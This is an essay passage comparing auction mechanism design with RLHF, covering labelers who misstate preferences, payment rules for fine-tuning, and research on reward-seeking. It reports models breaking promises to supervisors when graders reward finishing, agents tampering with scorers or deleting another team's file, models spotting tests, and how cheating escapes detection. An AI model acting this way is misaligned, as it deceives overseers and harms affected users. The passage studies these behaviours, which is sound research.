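People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 medical students who had just gone through the US system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. In a similar task with real money and a strategy-proof procedure, 23% misreported their preferences. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found similar misreporting in admissions to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology. Nearly a fifth of applicants ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, or left out the funded option, although the funding came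 with no conditions.

Participants' behaviour is weak evidence about a mechanism's incentives, because honest reports may come from people who haven't noticed a profitable lie, and dishonest ones from people who wrongly believe they have found one. Bid experiments are more informative because they measure the gain from lying directly, but only for the bids tried and the rivals present. The query-efficient test of Milionis and Pires requires control over every bidder's report, which a platform has in simulation but an advertiser never has. An advertiser who finds a gain of 0.05 has shown that the auction rewards lying. If she finds no gain, an untried bid may still be profitable, and her results may no longer apply once the platform retrains its network.

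## Learned reward models and oversight as mechanisms

Developers of language models also collect reports from people and turn them into an outcome. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their choices. This function takes a prompt and a response and estimates numerically how satisfied people would be with the response. The developer then trains the language model to give responses that score highly. An and Du treat RLHF and learned auctions as parts of one field, because both combine many people's preferences through a rule learned from data.

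Incentives matter in RLHF for two reasons. Labelers who care how the model turns out may misstate their preferences, much as bidders in an auction might. The language model may also learn to get high scores in ways its developer did not want. The model is then like a bidder and the scoring rule like an auction, but this comparison is much looser.

### Labelers who misstate their preferences

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each response by its scores on a few features and assumes that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those scores. One example has two labelers, two responses and two features (say, brevity and friendliness). The first labeler values only brevity and the second only friendliness, each with a weight of 1. The developer picks the response with the higher total reward.

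| Response | Brevity | Friendliness | Total if both are honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Honest reports lead to response A, which is worth 1/2 to the first labeler. If she pretends to dislike friendliness by reporting a weight of −1, response B wins and she gets 3/4, so her regret is 1/4. In a similar example, the same lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

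A lie can also harm others far more than it benefits the liar. With suitable numbers in another of their examples, one labeler gets 0.01 from response B and nothing from A, while the others together get almost 1 from A and nothing from B. Response B also scores highly on a feature that nobody values. By claiming to care strongly about that feature, the first labeler changes the choice from A to B, which gains her 0.01 and loses the others almost 1 in total. Low regret means that labelers have little reason to lie, but it doesn't limit the harm if one does.

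Auctions can make honesty optimal because they charge bidders for what they get. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, a strategy-proof rule for $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a voting rule without lotteries that can produce at least three outcomes and never rewards lying must always choose the same voter's favourite among those outcomes. Suppose each of ten labelers has a favourite response worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing one labeler's favourite yields a total reward of 1, while the shared second choice would yield 9.9.

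The extension to rules with lotteries has a gap because it assumes that every strategy-proof lottery is a mix of rules that follow one voter's first choice and rules that only pick from a fixed pair. A developer could instead pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between her top two responses, which is not such a mix. She would have no reason to lie, and the average total in this example would be about 5.4. That rule fails if each labeler has two private favourites ahead of the shared choice, so the $1/k$ limit may still be correct.

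### Using a median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the labelers' combined weight on it is positive, and as little as possible if that weight is negative. Only the sign of the combined weight matters, and if that weight is the median, a labeler can't change its sign by exaggerating. Suppose three labelers give friendliness weights of −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4. The average is −0.1, and the third labeler can make it positive by claiming a weight of 1. The median is also −0.1, but it stays the same whatever positive weight she claims.

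If the developer knew each labeler's reported weights exactly, this rule would be strategy-proof. In practice it has to estimate them from comparisons, and estimation errors can flip a sign. The algorithm therefore considers all weights that are consistent with the data and picks the model whose worst-case median reward is highest. With high probability, labeler $i$ can gain at most on the order of

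$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

by lying, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, and $\kappa_i$ is larger if her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. For ten features and 1,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.1. This covers labelers who answer every comparison as someone with different weights would, but not those who falsify only selected answers.

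The bound on lost quality is weaker. It has terms of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so adding labelers shrinks the first and increases the second. With $k = 100$ labelers, $d = 10$ features and $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons per labeler, the terms are 0.32 and 10, ignoring constants and the coverage factor. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons per labeler.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the median rule approaches the best possible model as labelers and data increase. Their proof requires the median weight to approach the average, which fails if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it strongly, with a weight of 0.9. The average is 0.3 and the median is −0.1, however many labelers there are, so the rule minimizes a feature that it should maximize. The assumption that features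 vary independently is also strong, and it fails in the two-response example above, where more brevity comes with less friendliness.

### Charging groups for their influence

Payments avoid this loss of quality. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximizes the groups' total reported reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

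Without payments, a group gains by understating how much it values the responses it likes least. Suppose the initial model produces responses A and B equally often, and there are two groups with one member each. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 1. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

| Group 1's report for B | Probability of A | Value to group 1 | Payment | Utility |
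|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The lie makes the model worth 0.061 more to group 1 but raises the group's payment by 0.091. The payment equals the value everyone else loses because group 1 takes part, with the penalty included, as in the affine maximizer auctions described earlier. Sun and colleagues prove that honest reports of size and preferences are optimal under this payment rule, and that an honest group never loses by taking part. For common penalties such as this one, they also prove that any other strategy-proof payment rule that never pays a group must charge at least as much.

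The platform must determine which model it would have trained without each group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra training, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the platform may end up paying a group.

They tested the payments on Llama 2 7B, an open language model, using two pairs of groups. One pair wanted harmlessness and humour, and the other wanted faithful and high-quality summaries. Without payments, groups gained by exaggerating their size or their differences, but with payments, honesty was best in every case. They tried only these two kinds of lie, so the main evidence is the proof.

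The proof requires the platform to find the true optimum, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A platform could instead fix a list of candidate models before anyone reports and find the exact best one among them. Errors in the reward models matter less, because if the rewards used in training differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of size $w$ gains at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying.

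### When the trained model responds to the reward

Suppose now that labelers are honest and the question is what the scoring rule rewards. For a task $x$, let $B(x)$ be everything the model is able to do, let $A(x)$ be the part its developer would accept, and let $r(x,b)$ be the score for behaviour $b$. The counterpart of regret is the *excess reward*

$$e(x) = \max_{b \in B(x)} r(x,b) \;-\; \max_{b \in A(x)} r(x,b).$$

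If a model's best honest program passes 8 of 10 tests, but the model could pass all 10 by cheating, the excess reward is 0.2. A bidder's possible reports stay the same as she gains experience, but $B(x)$ grows as models become more capable. A scoring rule that allows no excess reward for one model may therefore allow a large one for its successor.

Some researchers already think of AI systems as players in a designed game. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train networks to set a game's rules so that the players' equilibrium is good for society. They name interacting AI agents as one motivation. Their method assumes that the players' payoffs are known and that the players respond to those payoffs.

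A trained model may not be a player of this kind. It can reliably do what earns high reward without representing reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) credit this point to Turner (2022) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. On this view, training reinforces whatever scored well, and a new scoring rule changes the model only through more training. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models also respond to what they believe will be rewarded by their *grader*, the process that scores their outputs.

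### Do models side with their grader?

The test trains two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents state that the grader rewards some behaviour and that another authority, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The difference in how often the copies show the behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

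The documents need to put the authorities in conflict. If they covered only the grader, a model might adopt the behaviour because it inferred that users wanted it too. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model instead of putting them in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. They tested the method on three models, one each trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

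They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
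|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. More strikingly, it became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though the documents described leadership as wanting the opposite.

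Tests on neutral choices of coding style are evidence against the explanation that the late version simply absorbs documents better than the early one. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model tended to side with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), reports that a second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern as the promise test.

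Another comparison used models that the AI safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours this trait because following the grader scores well in many environments. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader also behaves identically to one that follows the developer, so training cannot penalize one without penalizing the other. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and versions without safety training may behave differently from the models that OpenAI releases. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that a model can respond to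 a scoring rule that it only believes is in force, which gives the comparison with a bidder some literal basis.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using.

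The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
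| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be due to chance, so developers evidently have a lot of influence over how often their models cheat. But a cheating rate doesn't measure excess reward, because a model may cheat where it gains little and not cheat where it would gain a lot. A low rate could mean that the model doesn't pursue reward, that it failed to find a way to cheat, or that it predicted the evaluator would notice.

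### What carries over from auctions

As in an auction, failing to find a way to cheat does not prove that none exists. Detection adds a second source of error, because cheating can go unnoticed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review the full record of each run and describes the resulting cheating rates as lower-bound estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

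An average can also hide failures concentrated in a few scenarios. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. In the second case, a developer who used the model mainly for tasks like those in that one scenario would see nearly 25 times the published rate.

The sample is also small. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks agents meet in use, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at no more than about 25%, with 95% confidence. A tighter inequality of the same kind gives about 14%. Repeating each scenario more often would barely lower these bounds, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

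Even these limits fail if use differs from testing, just as a bound on expected regret fails when bidders change. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the claim in its title. The claim is plausible, but the published rates don't test it, and they don't show that a model that is honest on small tasks stays honest on important ones.

Testing a model can change how it behaves. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples of models that treated a choice between user and grader as a test and answered accordingly. Measuring how often a model cheats therefore requires the model to behave as it would in use, whereas an auction can be tested without anyone behaving naturally, because the evaluator can enter both the honest report and the lie.

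### What does not carry over

A bidder's possible reports form a known space, so a solver can rule out profitable misreports region by region. A language model's response of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, is one of $10^{5000}$ possibilities, and small changes in wording can reverse its meaning. An agent can also change files and run programs, so its developer can't list in advance everything it might do.

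*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) gets around part of this problem by planting known, detectable ways to cheat in a set of coding and terminal tasks. Those cheats can then be counted automatically, without relying on a person or a language model to spot them. The benchmark also tests whether instructions prevent kinds of cheating that they don't mention. The count is reliable for the planted cheats but doesn't cover any others.

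The developer's side of the definition is equally hard to specify. In an auction, the mathematical model defines an honest report exactly, but the set of acceptable behaviour, $A(x)$, often depends on judgement. For example, whether an agent may delete an old file on a shared system depends on who still needs it, and the instructions may not cover that.

Every result on strategy-proofness starts from a formula for the bidder's utility, but there is also no agreed formula for what a model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is only one of several similar things a model might pursue, and that the others carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect another goal. If excess reward were zero on every task, a model that cared only about its score would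 have no reason to misbehave, but a model with another goal still might.

Nobody has yet found a counterpart to the menu for learned reward models and oversight. A seller can let a bidder have whichever entry she likes best, but a developer wants particular behaviour from a model and observes that behaviour only in part. Economists study this problem as contract design. It is one of the three test problems Thoma and colleagues use, but their networks only approximate how players will respond.

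Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* comes closest to a payment rule. It proposes giving models what they want, where that takes few resources, and withholding it if developers notice dangerous behaviour. The payment needed then depends on how reliably they notice. Suppose a model gains 0.2 from cheating and keeps it even if caught. If developers catch half of all cheating, the payment must be worth at least 0.4 to the model to make honesty the better choice. If they catch one case in twenty, it must be worth at least 4. Sun and colleagues can calculate their payments from the groups' reports, but a developer would have to estimate this one from an unknown detection rate, because counts of cheating leave out the undetected cases.
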